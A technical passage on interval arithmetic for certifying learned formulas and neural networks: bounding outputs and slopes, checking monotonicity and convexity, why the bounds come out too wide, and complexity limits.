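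To reduce the waste, Dick built the interval rules into the operations that create formulas. When the program generates a random formula, it builds the lower parts of the tree first, computes their intervals, and then chooses an operation that is defined on them. After a crossover or mutation, it recomputes the interval of the node above the changed part. If the result is undefined, it tries the other available operations in random order until one gives a valid interval, then moves up to the next node and repeats the check until it reaches the root. If no operation works, the formula gets a very poor score, as before. The repair can change the formula, for example by turning a division into an addition, so the program must score the repaired formula afresh.

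On most of eight further problems, this improved the fit faster than using intervals only to reject formulas. One of the problems was a sum of terms such as 1/(1 + x⁻⁴), where x can be zero. The new operators did about as well on it as protected ones, although Dick had expected the interval rules to make it very hard. He suspects the search found a substitute formula that avoided the division.

On three of the eight problems, however, the method still produced large errors on new data. Dick had estimated the input ranges from the training points, and in the worst case the test inputs often fell outside them. When he reran the four most troublesome problems with ranges from earlier work or from the full data set, the destructive overfitting disappeared. The interval check worked as intended in both sets of runs, but the first set used the wrong input ranges.

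### Carrying the rules through a neural network

The inclusion theorem applies to neural networks too, since a network is a large formula made of the same operations. A typical layer takes an input vector x and computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. It then applies an activation function to each component of the result. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

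For the first of these steps, it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, half its width. Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, give the rule in this form. The new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The result of the step therefore lies in

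Wμ + b ± |W|r.

The absolute values appear because each input can move either way from its centre. Output i is largest when each input j is rⱼ above its centre if the weight Wᵢⱼ is positive, or rⱼ below if the weight is negative. Either way, the shift in input j raises the output by |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. Inputs in a box vary independently, so they can all take these values at once, and the bound is exact for each output of this step taken alone.

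In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) write the same rule in terms of interval endpoints. To compute an output's lower bound, they use an input's lower endpoint where the weight is positive and its upper endpoint where the weight is negative, and they do the reverse for the upper bound.

The activation step is easier. ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh never fall as their input rises, so the program applies them to the two ends of the input interval. Some newer activations need the same care as the sine. The SiLU, z · σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid, falls to a minimum of about −0.278 near z = −1.278 and then rises. Over [−2, 0], its end values are about −0.238 and 0, so a program that checked only the ends would miss the minimum.

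The intervals from one layer become the input box for the next until the program reaches the output. This procedure is called interval bound propagation (IBP). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that its bounds can be "quite weak for general networks".

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to see this:

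f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1].

The input has centre 0 and radius 1. Both units multiply it by 1, and the first also adds 0.5, so their values before ReLU lie in 0.5 ± 1 = [−0.5, 1.5] and 0 ± 1 = [−1, 1]. ReLU turns these intervals into [0, 1.5], with centre and radius 0.75, and [0, 1], with centre and radius 0.5. The output weights are 2 and −1, so the output has centre 2 · 0.75 − 1 · 0.5 = 1 and radius 2 · 0.75 + |−1| · 0.5 = 2, which gives the enclosure [−1, 3].

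The true image is [0, 2]. Up to x = −0.5, both units output zero, and so does the network. Between x = −0.5 and x = 0, only the first unit is active, so the output is 2x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. Beyond x = 0, both are active, so the output is 2x + 1 − x = x + 1, which rises from 1 to 2. To reach the enclosure's lower end of −1, the first unit would have to output 0 while the second outputs 1, but the first requires x to be −0.5 or less and the second requires x to be 1. The requirement f ≥ 0 therefore holds, but the enclosure does not settle it, as was the case for the formula.

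### How much the bounds cost

An interval evaluation usually takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary one. In the running example, addition, subtraction, powers and division by a constant each take two ordinary operations instead of one, and the product xy takes four, so the seven operations in the table become sixteen, plus a few comparisons. In a network layer, the program multiplies a matrix by a vector twice, once for the centres and once for the radii, which roughly doubles the computation.

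Sampling a million points takes a million ordinary evaluations. Searching for the exact minimum and maximum also takes many evaluations, and interval bounds avoid that search. Faza and colleagues work with networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations, where a search needs two optimisations for every output, each with many evaluations of the network. If the network predicts the stress at every point of a mesh, the total is twice the number of mesh points multiplied by the number of evaluations per optimisation.

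A symbolic regression program already has to evaluate each candidate formula on every data point to measure its error. Pennachin and colleagues note that the amount of computation the interval check needs depends on the size of the formula, not on the number of data points. Haider and colleagues found that the check took less computation than measuring the error. A program can also run the check first and skip the error calculation for any formula it rejects, as Kronberger and colleagues do.

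## Bounding the partial derivatives

Monotonicity in x is a constraint on ∂f/∂x, so certifying it requires an interval that encloses that derivative over the whole box. If the interval's lower end is zero or more, f never decreases as x increases within the box. This follows from the mean value theorem, which states that a smooth function's average slope between any two points equals its slope at some point between them.

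Take two points of the box that differ only in x. Call them (a, z) and (b, z), where a < b and z stands for all the other inputs. The straight line between them stays inside the box. By the mean value theorem, there is some c between a and b with

f(b, z) − f(a, z) = ∂f/∂x(c, z) · (b − a).

The mean value theorem does not specify c, but the enclosure covers the slope at every point of the box, including (c, z). That slope is zero or more and b − a is positive, so f(b, z) ≥ f(a, z). Checking the slope at a set of test points would not prove this, because c may not be one of them.

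The theorem also requires f to be continuous between the two points. For example, −1/x has slope 1/x², which is at least 1 everywhere on [−1, 1] except at 0, where it is undefined. But the function falls from 1 at x = −1 to −1 at x = 1 because it has a pole at 0. A program that evaluated 1/[0, 1] as [1, ∞) and ignored the division by zero would wrongly certify this function as increasing. The previous section's rule about undefined operations therefore applies to the derivative as well as to the function.

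The converse of the result is false. A smooth increasing function has no negative slopes, but the enclosure of its slope can still include negative values if it is wider than the slope's true range.

### Differentiating the formula first

If the learned function is a formula, the most direct method is to differentiate it symbolically and evaluate the result with the interval rules. For the running example, f(x, y) = x³/3 − x²/2 + xy on x in [0, 1] and y in [0.5, 1], this gives:

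- ∂f/∂y = x, with enclosure [0, 1]
- ∂f/∂x = x² − x + y, with enclosure [0, 1] − [0, 1] + [0.5, 1] = [−0.5, 2]

The first enclosure proves that f increases in y. The second doesn't establish whether f increases in x. To reach −0.5, x would have to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second at the same time. Settling the question requires splitting the box.

Symbolic differentiation is especially simple for the interaction-transformation expressions that Kronberger and colleagues used in one of their two algorithms. These are sums of the form

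f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · tᵢ(pᵢ(x)), where pᵢ(x) = x₁^kᵢ₁ · x₂^kᵢ₂ · … · x_d^kᵢd.

Each pᵢ is a product of powers of the inputs (the interaction), each tᵢ is a function of one variable, such as a sine or a logarithm (the transformation), and each wᵢ is a weight. The running example has this form, with three terms that leave pᵢ unchanged and weights of 1/3, −1/2 and 1. By the chain rule, the slope in input j is

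∂f/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ · tᵢ′(pᵢ(x)) · kᵢⱼ · pᵢ(x)/xⱼ.

It is best to compute the quotient pᵢ/xⱼ by lowering the exponent of xⱼ in pᵢ by one. For the term xy, lowering the exponent of x leaves y, which has the interval [0.5, 1]. Dividing the interval of xy by the interval of x would fail because x can be zero.

Kronberger and colleagues allow transformations whose derivatives can all be written with functions their program already has, so it can bound slopes without a general algebra system. It can handle second derivatives in the same way. However, this approach limits the choice of formulas. For example, log(x + y) is excluded because the logarithm acts on a sum.

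### Computing values and slopes together

The symbolic derivative of a long formula can be much longer than the formula, since the product rule repeats both factors. Automatic differentiation avoids writing out the derivative. It evaluates the formula once, step by step, and computes both the value and the slope at each step.

Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, do this with intervals. They start from dual numbers, written a + bε, where a is a value and b is its slope. Three of the rules are:

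- (a + bε) + (c + dε) = (a + c) + (b + d)ε
- (a + bε) · (c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε
- g(a + bε) = g(a) + g′(a)·b·ε

The second is the product rule and the third is the chain rule. In the interval version, a, b, c and d become intervals. To find the slope in x, the program gives x a starting slope of 1 and every other input a starting slope of 0. For the running example, this produces:

| Expression | Value | Slope in x |
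|---|---|---|
| x | [0, 1] | [1, 1] |
| y | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0] |
| x³/3 | [0, 1/3] | x² · 1 = [0, 1] |
| x²/2 | [0, 0.5] | x · 1 = [0, 1] |
| xy | [0, 1] | x · 0 + y · 1 = [0.5, 1] |
| f | [−0.5, 4/3] | [−0.5, 2] |

One run gives enclosures of the output and the slope, and both match the earlier results. The bounds on each are guaranteed because every step uses an interval rule that covers all possible results.

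This "forward" version needs a separate run for each input whose slope matters. That takes little computation for a formula with three inputs, or for a network when only one quantity matters, such as the amount of haze in a photograph. With hundreds of inputs and one output, working backwards from the output is better because it gives the slopes in all inputs in one run.

Derivatives are usually harder to bound than values because computing them takes more non-linear operations, each of which can widen the interval. In *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023) count two multiplications in the derivative for each multiplication in the original calculation, and four non-linear operations for each division. They compared plain interval bounds with those of their own tool, Pasado, which bounds the whole expression produced by the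 product, quotient or chain rule at once.

The interval bounds were on average about four times as wide as Pasado's on the Black–Scholes formula for the price of a financial option. They were far worse on a longer calculation, which simulated a chemical reaction over 8 to 16 time steps with a neural network supplying the rate of change. In 492 of 512 test configurations, the interval bounds on the slope were wider than 10²⁰ and therefore useless. For one configuration, Pasado proved that the concentration falls as a reaction rate rises, at all 16 steps. Pasado took 47 seconds on average, against 0.12 seconds for plain intervals. Interval differentiation is fast enough to be worth trying first, but on long chains of operations its bounds will often be too wide to show whether a constraint holds.

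### Working backwards through a network

A neural network alternates between multiplying by weights and applying an activation function, so the chain rule turns its derivative into a product of matrices. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, write it for a network with H layers as

W_H · Σ_{H−1} · W_{H−1} · … · Σ₁ · W₁.

The W matrices hold the weights. Each Σ is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of one layer's activation functions. The weights are fixed, so only the Σ matrices can make the derivative vary over the box.

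For a ReLU unit, the slope is 0 when its input is negative and 1 when it is positive. This factor is the unit's ReLU gate. A closed gate (0) blocks any change coming from the layer below, and an open one (1) passes it on unaltered. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, present a verifier called ReluVal that bounds the derivative in two passes. The forward pass bounds the input of every unit and sets its gate:

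- 0 if the upper end of the unit's input interval is zero or less
- 1 if the lower end is zero or more
- [0, 1] if the interval has zero in its interior

The backward pass starts with the weights of the output layer. It multiplies them by the gates of the last hidden layer, multiplies the result by that layer's weight matrix, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs. Once the calculation includes an uncertain gate, the entries are intervals, so the matrix products must use interval multiplication and addition.

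The two-unit network from the previous section, f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], shows how this works. The inputs of the two units lie in [−0.5, 1.5] and [−1, 1]. Both intervals contain positive and negative numbers, so both gates are [0, 1]. The slope is 2 times the first gate minus the second, which gives the enclosure

2 · [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2].

The true slope is 0 up to x = −0.5, 2 from there to x = 0, and 1 after that, so the function never decreases. The enclosure does not prove this because it includes −1. A slope of −1 is impossible because it would require the first gate to be closed (x below −0.5) and the second to be open (x above 0).

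In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit contributes its output weight times its gate times its input weight to the partial derivative. If all the gates are uncertain, the lower end of the enclosure is the sum of the negative weight products, since the positive contributions could all be switched off. The check then succeeds only if no unit has a negative product, and such a network is monotonic by construction anyway. To certify any other network, some gates must be fixed at 1, with positive contributions large enough to outweigh the negative ones. A smaller box helps because it leaves fewer gates uncertain.

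Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, use the same kind of backward pass to measure how strongly an image classifier depends on parts of the image that should not matter. They say it takes at most four times the computation of an ordinary forward and backward pass. For ordinarily trained networks, the upper and lower bounds on the slope for irrelevant pixels were on average about 500 apart on one data set and about 6,700 apart on another. Bounds that far apart will rarely show whether a slope is positive or negative. If every gate is fixed at 0 or 1, the network is linear on the box and the slopes are exact, so Ghitu and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they describe the interval bounds as always loose.

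Computing the exact range is much harder. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that finding the maximum size of the gradient, measured as the sum of the absolute slopes, is NP-complete even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) bounds the gates and slopes with linear functions, a compromise between exact ranges and plain intervals.

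Smooth activation functions have no gates, but the program must still bound their slopes. The slope of the sigmoid is greatest at 0, where it is 1/4, and falls towards zero on both sides. If a unit's input interval contains 0, the largest slope is 1/4 and the smallest is at the end farther from 0. Over [−2, 2], the slope is about 0.105 at both ends, so a program that checked only the ends would miss the larger slopes between them. This mistake is easy to make because the sigmoid itself is monotonic, so its range can be found from the two ends. Ghitu and colleagues give only the rule for monotonic functions, which works for the slope of ReLU, which steps up from 0 to 1, but not for the slope of a sigmoid.

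The SiLU's output falls before it rises, so its slope can be negative. Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, gives the lowest slope as about −0.10, at an input of about −2.40, and the highest as about 1.10, at an input of about 2.40. A program can find the exact range of slopes over any interval by comparing the slopes at the interval's endpoints and at whichever of these two inputs lie inside it.

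### Slopes at the kinks

ReLU has no ordinary derivative at its kink at 0, so the Clarke gradient is usually used instead. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) defines it as the set of limits of derivatives along all sequences of differentiable points that approach the kink, together with everything between those limits (the convex hull). For a function of one input, this set is an interval. ReLU has slope 0 to the left of 0 and slope 1 to the right, so its Clarke gradient at 0 is [0, 1]. For the two-unit network, the Clarke gradient is [0, 2] at x = −0.5 and [1, 2] at x = 0. Away from kinks, the Clarke gradient contains only the ordinary slope.

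The gate interval [0, 1] therefore covers a unit whose input is positive in one part of the box and negative in another, as well as one whose input is exactly zero. The monotonicity proof also remains valid despite the kinks. As *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) points out, all points with the same pattern of open and closed gates have the same derivative. Along any straight line, the network's output thus consists of finitely many straight pieces, joined without jumps. If the enclosure rules out negative slopes, the output never falls along the line.

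Applying the usual rules of calculus to Clarke gradients gives a set that contains the true Clarke gradient but may be larger. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But at x = 0, each of the two terms has the Clarke gradient [0, 1], and the sum rule gives [0, 2]. The larger set is still valid for a certificate, which only needs bounds that contain every true slope.

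Ordinary automatic differentiation software can produce false counterexamples. It returns a single number for the slope of ReLU at 0, and Laurel and colleagues note that this number is an arbitrary choice from [0, 1]. If the software uses 0, it reports a slope of −0.5 at x = 0 for the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 0.5x. This suggests that the function is decreasing there, but the function equals 0.5x, which increases everywhere. A program should therefore confirm a counterexample by finding two inputs for which the output moves in the wrong direction.

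Functions such as min and max also have kinks. In their dual-number method, Laurel and colleagues take the slope of whichever argument is smaller in a minimum. If the two value intervals overlap, either argument might be smaller, so they take an interval that covers both slopes. Their worked example adjusts the contrast of a pixel with brightness 0.95 by the formula

min(1, (0.95 − 0.5α)/(1 − α)), with α in [0, 0.1].

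The second argument rises from 0.95 to exactly 1, so the cap has no effect on this range. But the interval calculation puts the argument's value in [0.9, 1.05], which overlaps the constant 1, so it has to widen the slope enclosure from [0.4, 0.62] to [0, 0.62] to include the constant's slope of 0. The loose bounds on the value therefore loosen the bounds on the slope, whose true value stays between 0.45 and 0.56 until α reaches 0.1.

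A program with "if" statements can have jumps as well as kinks. For example, a function that returns x when x is at most 0 and x − 1 otherwise has slope 1 on both sides of 0, but its output drops by 1 as x passes 0. Bounding the slopes of the two branches would not detect this drop. Laurel and colleagues therefore require the branches to give the same value where they meet. No algorithm can check this for every program, so they leave it to the programmer or to a separate analysis that may not always give an answer.

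### Convexity needs a second derivative

To check convexity in x, a program computes an interval that contains every value of ∂²f/∂x² over the domain. If the interval's lower end is zero or more, the slope never falls as x rises, so f is convex in x. This is the same proof as before, applied to the slope instead of the output. Applying any of the methods for smooth functions twice gives the second derivative.

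For the running example, the second derivative in x is 2x − 1. At x = 0 it is −1, so we know that f is not convex in x without computing an enclosure.

This test doesn't work for ReLU networks. Their second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it does not exist. A program that ignored the kinks would certify every ReLU network as both convex and concave. The two-unit network is neither, because its slope goes from 0 to 2 and then back to 1. A ReLU network with one input is convex exactly when its slope never falls from one straight piece to the next, going left to right.

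With smooth activations such as tanh, the test is valid, but the bounds tend to be looser than for first derivatives. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation*, compared intervals with zonotopes, which also record linear relationships between quantities. On a task that involved explaining a neural network's output, zonotopes were up to 4.76 times as precise as intervals for first derivatives and up to 6.98 times for second derivatives.

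### Using two corners to bound the output

A monotonicity certificate also helps check the range of the output. If f increases in every input, its lowest value is at the corner of the box where every input is at its lower end, and its highest value is at the opposite corner. If f decreases in some input, the lowest value is at that input's upper end and the highest value is at its lower end. If f is continuous, evaluating it at these two corners gives the exact image, since f takes every value in between.

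The previous section found the image of the running example, [0, 5/6], from the corner values f(0, 0.5) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 5/6. This image satisfies the requirement 0 ≤ f ≤ 1, which the enclosure [−0.5, 4/3] could neither prove nor disprove. The argument depends on f increasing in both inputs, and the program has so far certified this only for y. Once it certifies the same for x, two ordinary evaluations give the range.

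A certificate for only some of the inputs can also tighten the bounds. The program computes the lower bound with each certified input fixed at the end of its interval where f is lowest, and the upper bound with it fixed at the other end. The remaining inputs keep their intervals. In the running example, fixing y alone leaves the bounds at −0.5 and 4/3, because x is what makes them loose.

ReluVal replaces an input's interval with its two endpoints if the backward pass shows that an output's slope in that input has the same sign throughout the box. That input then needs no splitting, and Wang and colleagues found that this monotonicity check reduced the number of splits needed to verify properties of their test networks.

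The argument works for the range of a single output, but for a property that compares two outputs, the program has to establish the sign of the slope of their difference. For example, x and x² both increase on [0, 1] and are equal at both ends, but they differ by 0.25 at x = 0.5. Checking only the ends would wrongly confirm that they never differ by more than 0.2. The slope of x − x² is 1 − 2x, which changes sign within the interval.

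Meyer extends the corner method to slopes of uncertain sign. Suppose the slope in x lies in [−a, b], where a is positive and no larger than b, and x ranges over [l, u]. Adding ax to f raises every slope by a, so f + ax is increasing. Comparing its values at l, x and u gives

f(l) − a(u − l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u) + a(u − l).

The program can therefore treat f as increasing, as long as it extends the result at each end by a times the width of the interval. If b is smaller than a, it treats f as decreasing and extends the result at each end by b times the width. With several inputs, it adds the extensions together.

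In the running example, the slope in x lies in [−0.5, 2] and x has width 1, so the method extends [0, 5/6] by 0.5 at each end. The result is [−0.5, 4/3], the same as the original enclosure. For the two-unit network, the corner values are 0 and 2, the slope can be as low as −1 and the box has width 2, so the result is [−2, 4], which is wider than the [−1, 3] from interval bound propagation.

Meyer's algorithm applies the method to every run of consecutive layers, from single layers up to the full network, and keeps the overlap of the resulting intervals for each layer. Short runs have tighter slope bounds, but long runs keep more of the connection between the output and the original inputs, so it is hard to know in advance which will give tighter intervals. A network with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 such runs, so the work grows with the square of the depth.

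## Why the bounds come out too wide

In the running example, interval arithmetic has so far failed to prove that f stays between 0 and 1 or that f increases in x, though both are true. The rule for each operation is exact, so the excess width must come from combining the operations.

### One variable treated as two

The simplest example is x − x with x in [0, 1]. The difference is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The rule uses only the two intervals, which don't show that both operands are the same x, so it includes every difference s − t with s and t chosen independently from [0, 1]. To reach −1, x would have to be 0 before the minus sign and 1 after it. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. The excess width, defined as the width of the enclosure minus the width of the image, is 2 here, twice the width of the input interval.

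The slope of the running example, x² − x + y with x in [0, 1] and y in [0.5, 1], has the same problem. Its enclosure was [−0.5, 2], because the calculation let x be 0 in one term and 1 in the other. Its true range is [0.25, 1], because x² − x ranges from −0.25 (at x = 0.5) to 0 (at x = 0 and x = 1).

In ordinary arithmetic, a fall in one term can offset a rise in another, but interval widths never offset each other. Brucker and Stell (2025), in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, give a machine-checked proof that the width of a sum equals the sum of the widths, and the same is true of a difference. In the example, x² and x each have width 1 and y has width 0.5, so the enclosure has width 2.5, while the true range has width 0.75.

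Repeating a variable does not widen the bounds if all its occurrences push the result in the same direction. On [0, 1], x³ + x gives [0, 2], which is exact, because both terms are lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1. The bounds come out too wide when one occurrence pushes the result up while another pushes it down.

### When the enclosure is exact

The natural interval extension gives the exact image if the expression is continuous on the box and contains each variable at most once. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) credits this theorem to Moore's 1966 book.

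Interval bounds are exact when each variable appears only once in the expression, because the two sides of any operation then share no variables. Suppose the left side takes the value s at one point of the box and the right side takes the value t at another. Taking the left side's variables from the first point and the right side's from the second gives a single point of the box that produces both values, so each pair the interval rule covers comes from some input. For example, x appears once in 1/(1 + x²), which gets exact bounds on [−2, 2], as an earlier section showed. Writing x² as x · x makes x appear twice, and the bounds are no longer exact.

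Continuity matters because an interval can't have a gap. In (1/x)², x occurs only once, and the true range on [−1, 1], leaving out x = 0, is [1, ∞). But 1/x is either at most −1 or at least 1, so a program that represents its values as one interval must include the gap between −1 and 1. Squaring that interval gives [0, ∞).

Most learned formulas repeat variables, and many cannot be rewritten to avoid this. In the running example, x appears in all three terms.

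### How the excess grows with the box

If no operation in an expression has an unbounded slope on the intervals it receives, the excess width shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the box. The table shows the rate for (x − y)/(x + y), which *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* evaluates for x in [6, 8] and y in [2, 4]. The table keeps the intervals centred on 7 and 3 and changes their width.

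| Width of each input | Enclosure | True range | Excess width | Excess ÷ input width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | [0.3972, 0.4028] | [0.398, 0.402] | 0.0016 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | [0.373, 0.429] | [0.38, 0.42] | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| 2 | [0.167, 0.75] | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.183 | 0.09 |
| 4 | [0, 1.33] | [0, 0.8] | 0.533 | 0.13 |
| 6 | [−0.5, 2.5] | [−0.2, 1] | 1.8 | 0.30 |

In the first two rows, a box ten times as wide has ten times the excess. For wide boxes, the excess grows faster than the width, because the lower end of the divisor's interval approaches zero, which makes the quotient grow rapidly.

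The true range also narrows in proportion to the box, so on a small box the enclosure may still be 40% too wide, as in the first two rows. The absolute error does shrink, however. If a constraint holds with some margin, the enclosure proves it once the error falls below that margin.

When a function's slope is unbounded, narrowing the box can reduce the excess width less than proportionally. For example, √x − √x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives it the enclosure [−√h, √h] on [0, h], so making the box a hundred times narrower reduces the excess only tenfold.

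### Non-linear operations

In a linear expression, repeated variables can be collected: x + 2y − 3x becomes 2y − 2x, and the problem disappears. There is no such step for x² − x. Non-linear operations also magnify any excess that reaches them. Brucker and Stell prove that the width of a product X · Y is at most

|X| · w(Y) + |Y| · w(X),

where w is the width of an interval and |X| is the largest absolute value in X. Each factor's width is multiplied by the size of the other factor, so an overestimate in either one carries through to the product.

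Nested products can repeat this many times. Suppose t starts in [0.9, 1.1], and each step replaces t by t · (2 − t). The true range shrinks quickly toward 1. It is [0.99, 1] after one step and [0.9999, 1] after two. Interval arithmetic instead gives [0.81, 1.21] after one step and about [0.64, 1.44] after two, and the width of its interval doubles at each of the first four steps, from 0.2 to 3.2. By then the computed interval for 2 − t includes negative values, and the width grows faster, to about 10 after the fifth step and 66 after the sixth.

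Interval division can fail when the bounds on the divisor are too wide. On [0, 1], the divisor in 1/(x² − x + 0.3) is never below 0.05, but interval arithmetic encloses it in [−0.7, 1.3]. That interval contains zero, so the division rule gives no finite bound.

### How depth adds to the excess

Interval arithmetic passes a box from each layer of a neural network to the next, and a box doesn't include how the values in it depend on one another. If a layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1], each output ranges over [−2, 2], and the interval rule gives exactly that range. But the pair (h₁, h₂) fills only a diamond inside the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. For example, h₁ = 2 requires both inputs to be 1, which makes h₂ = 0. The next layer receives the whole square, which has twice the diamond's area and includes corners such as (2, 2) that no input produces.

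If the second layer repeats the same calculation, its first output is h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2], but the interval calculation gives [−4, 4]. Each further pair of layers doubles the overestimate again, so after ten layers the bounds are 32 times too wide, even though every layer's bounds are exact for the box it receives. This is another form of the dependency problem, because the network written as one formula repeats each input many times.

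*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) derives the general rule for networks without activation functions. If every input can move by up to ε from its centre, the outputs of a two-layer network can actually move by up to |W₂W₁|ε, where the bars replace each entry of a matrix by its absolute value and ε stands for a vector with the same entry throughout. Interval bound propagation gives |W₂||W₁|ε, which can be larger because it takes absolute values before positive and negative paths from an input to an output can cancel. The two agree for every box only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign.

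Ordinary networks are far from meeting this condition. Mao and colleagues measure tightness, the true width divided by the width from interval bound propagation, so 1 means exact. For two linear layers with random weights and 500 hidden units, tightness is about 0.056, so the bounds are roughly 18 times too wide. In their analysis, tightness at random weights falls with the square root of the number of hidden units and exponentially with the number of layers, and they saw the same pattern in ReLU networks. A small image classifier trained on adversarial examples (inputs chosen to cause mistakes) but without interval bounds had a tightness of 0.001 to 0.007. Networks trained with interval bounds reached 0.80 to 0.98 but were less accurate.

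### Gate patterns that no input produces

Bounds on a ReLU network's slope have a similar weakness, because they also cover combinations of open and closed gates that cannot occur, as in the two-unit network. In a larger network, most combinations may be impossible. For example, ten ReLU units in a single hidden layer have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With one input, at most eleven of these can occur, because the ten kinks divide the line into at most eleven pieces, each with one combination. With two inputs, at most 56 can occur.

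A staircase shows how much this can matter:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) − … − ReLU(x − 9), with x in [−1, 10].

The slope alternates between 0 and 1, so f never decreases. All ten gates are uncertain on this box, so interval arithmetic encloses the slope in [−5, 5]. The slope would be −5 only if the five units with a minus sign were active and the other five were not. This can't happen, because the last unit is active only when x is above 9, and then all the others are active too.

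A certificate is still correct if the bounds include impossible patterns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that such approximations may add activations that no true input can produce, but must never exclude an activation that a true input can produce.

### Why no fast method is always exact

A better algorithm can remove some of this excess, but it cannot be both fast and exact in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even for polynomials, finding the exact range over a box is NP-hard, according to *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017). If the number of variables is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm exists, but it is too slow to be practical.

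Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking whether a ReLU network is monotonic in a given input is co-NP-complete. Problems in co-NP have short, easily checked proofs when the answer is "no". Here the proof is a pair of inputs between which the output moves the wrong way. "Complete" means that a fast algorithm for this problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in co-NP.

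Wurm's proof turns a question about logic into a question about monotonicity. Start with a logical formula whose variables can be true or false. Wurm builds from it a ReLU network g(z) with outputs between 0 and 1. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, g is zero everywhere. Otherwise, g is positive somewhere. Now add an input t in [0, 1] and define

M(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t).

If g is zero everywhere, M is always zero and never falls as t rises. If g(z) = c > 0 for some z, M falls from c at t = 0 to zero at t = c. So M is non-decreasing in t exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment, and deciding that is a standard co-NP-complete problem.

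Wurm notes that the result for ReLU networks was already known from work on rules extracted from networks, and extends the argument to other activations. For sigmoidal networks the problem is ∀ℝ-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a condition built from polynomial equations and inequalities holds for all real numbers. This makes it at least as hard as any problem in co-NP, and possibly harder. In Wurm's view, this is why existing monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear models or sometimes give no answer.

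These results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be easy to check. But if P ≠ NP, as is usually conjectured, any method that is fast and sound on every network, such as interval arithmetic, must leave some true constraints unproved.

### The three-point theorem

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that choosing a network to suit interval arithmetic has limits, even with one input and three data points.

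Suppose a network's output must be positive at every input less than 1 away from 0, and negative at every input less than 1 away from −2 or 2. The function 1 − |x| satisfies this, and a small ReLU network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On [−r, r], its true minimum is 1 − r, which is positive for every r below 1. Interval bound propagation gives [1 − 2r, 1], because its bounds allow both ReLU outputs to equal r at once. It therefore proves the requirement around 0 only for r below 0.5.

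Mirman and colleagues show that no ReLU network of any size or shape allows a proof at every radius below 1. Such a network would have to output exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, since its sign changes there. They prove that whenever a ReLU network outputs the same value at two points, some interval strictly between them has an enclosure containing that value. So at some radius below 1, the enclosure for the interval around 0 contains the output 0, and the proof fails.

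Their result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger because it applies even when the regions are far apart. The points are now 2, 4, 6 and so on, with target outputs alternating between −1 and +1, and the sign must be right within a distance α of each point. No network with one hidden layer allows an interval proof for 2/α + 5 or more points (rounding 2/α up). With α = 0.5, this rules out a proof for nine or more points. The network's output must keep changing direction, which requires many rising and falling terms. As in the staircase, these terms cancel in the true output but add up in the interval calculation.

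Both theorems assume a single pass of plain interval arithmetic over each region, so they don't rule out getting tighter bounds by splitting a region. For example, cutting [−r, r] at 0 makes the bounds for 1 − |x| exact. The three-point theorem also requires the proof to work for every radius up to the midpoint. If a radius of 0.99 is enough, some network allows the proof. This follows from *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020), which extends an earlier result for ReLU to most common activations. For any continuous function on a bounded domain and any error δ above zero, the paper shows how to build a network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true range on every box.

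However, their construction can be exponentially large, and they prove that no efficient one exists under standard assumptions. It is therefore little help for checking a network that is already trained.

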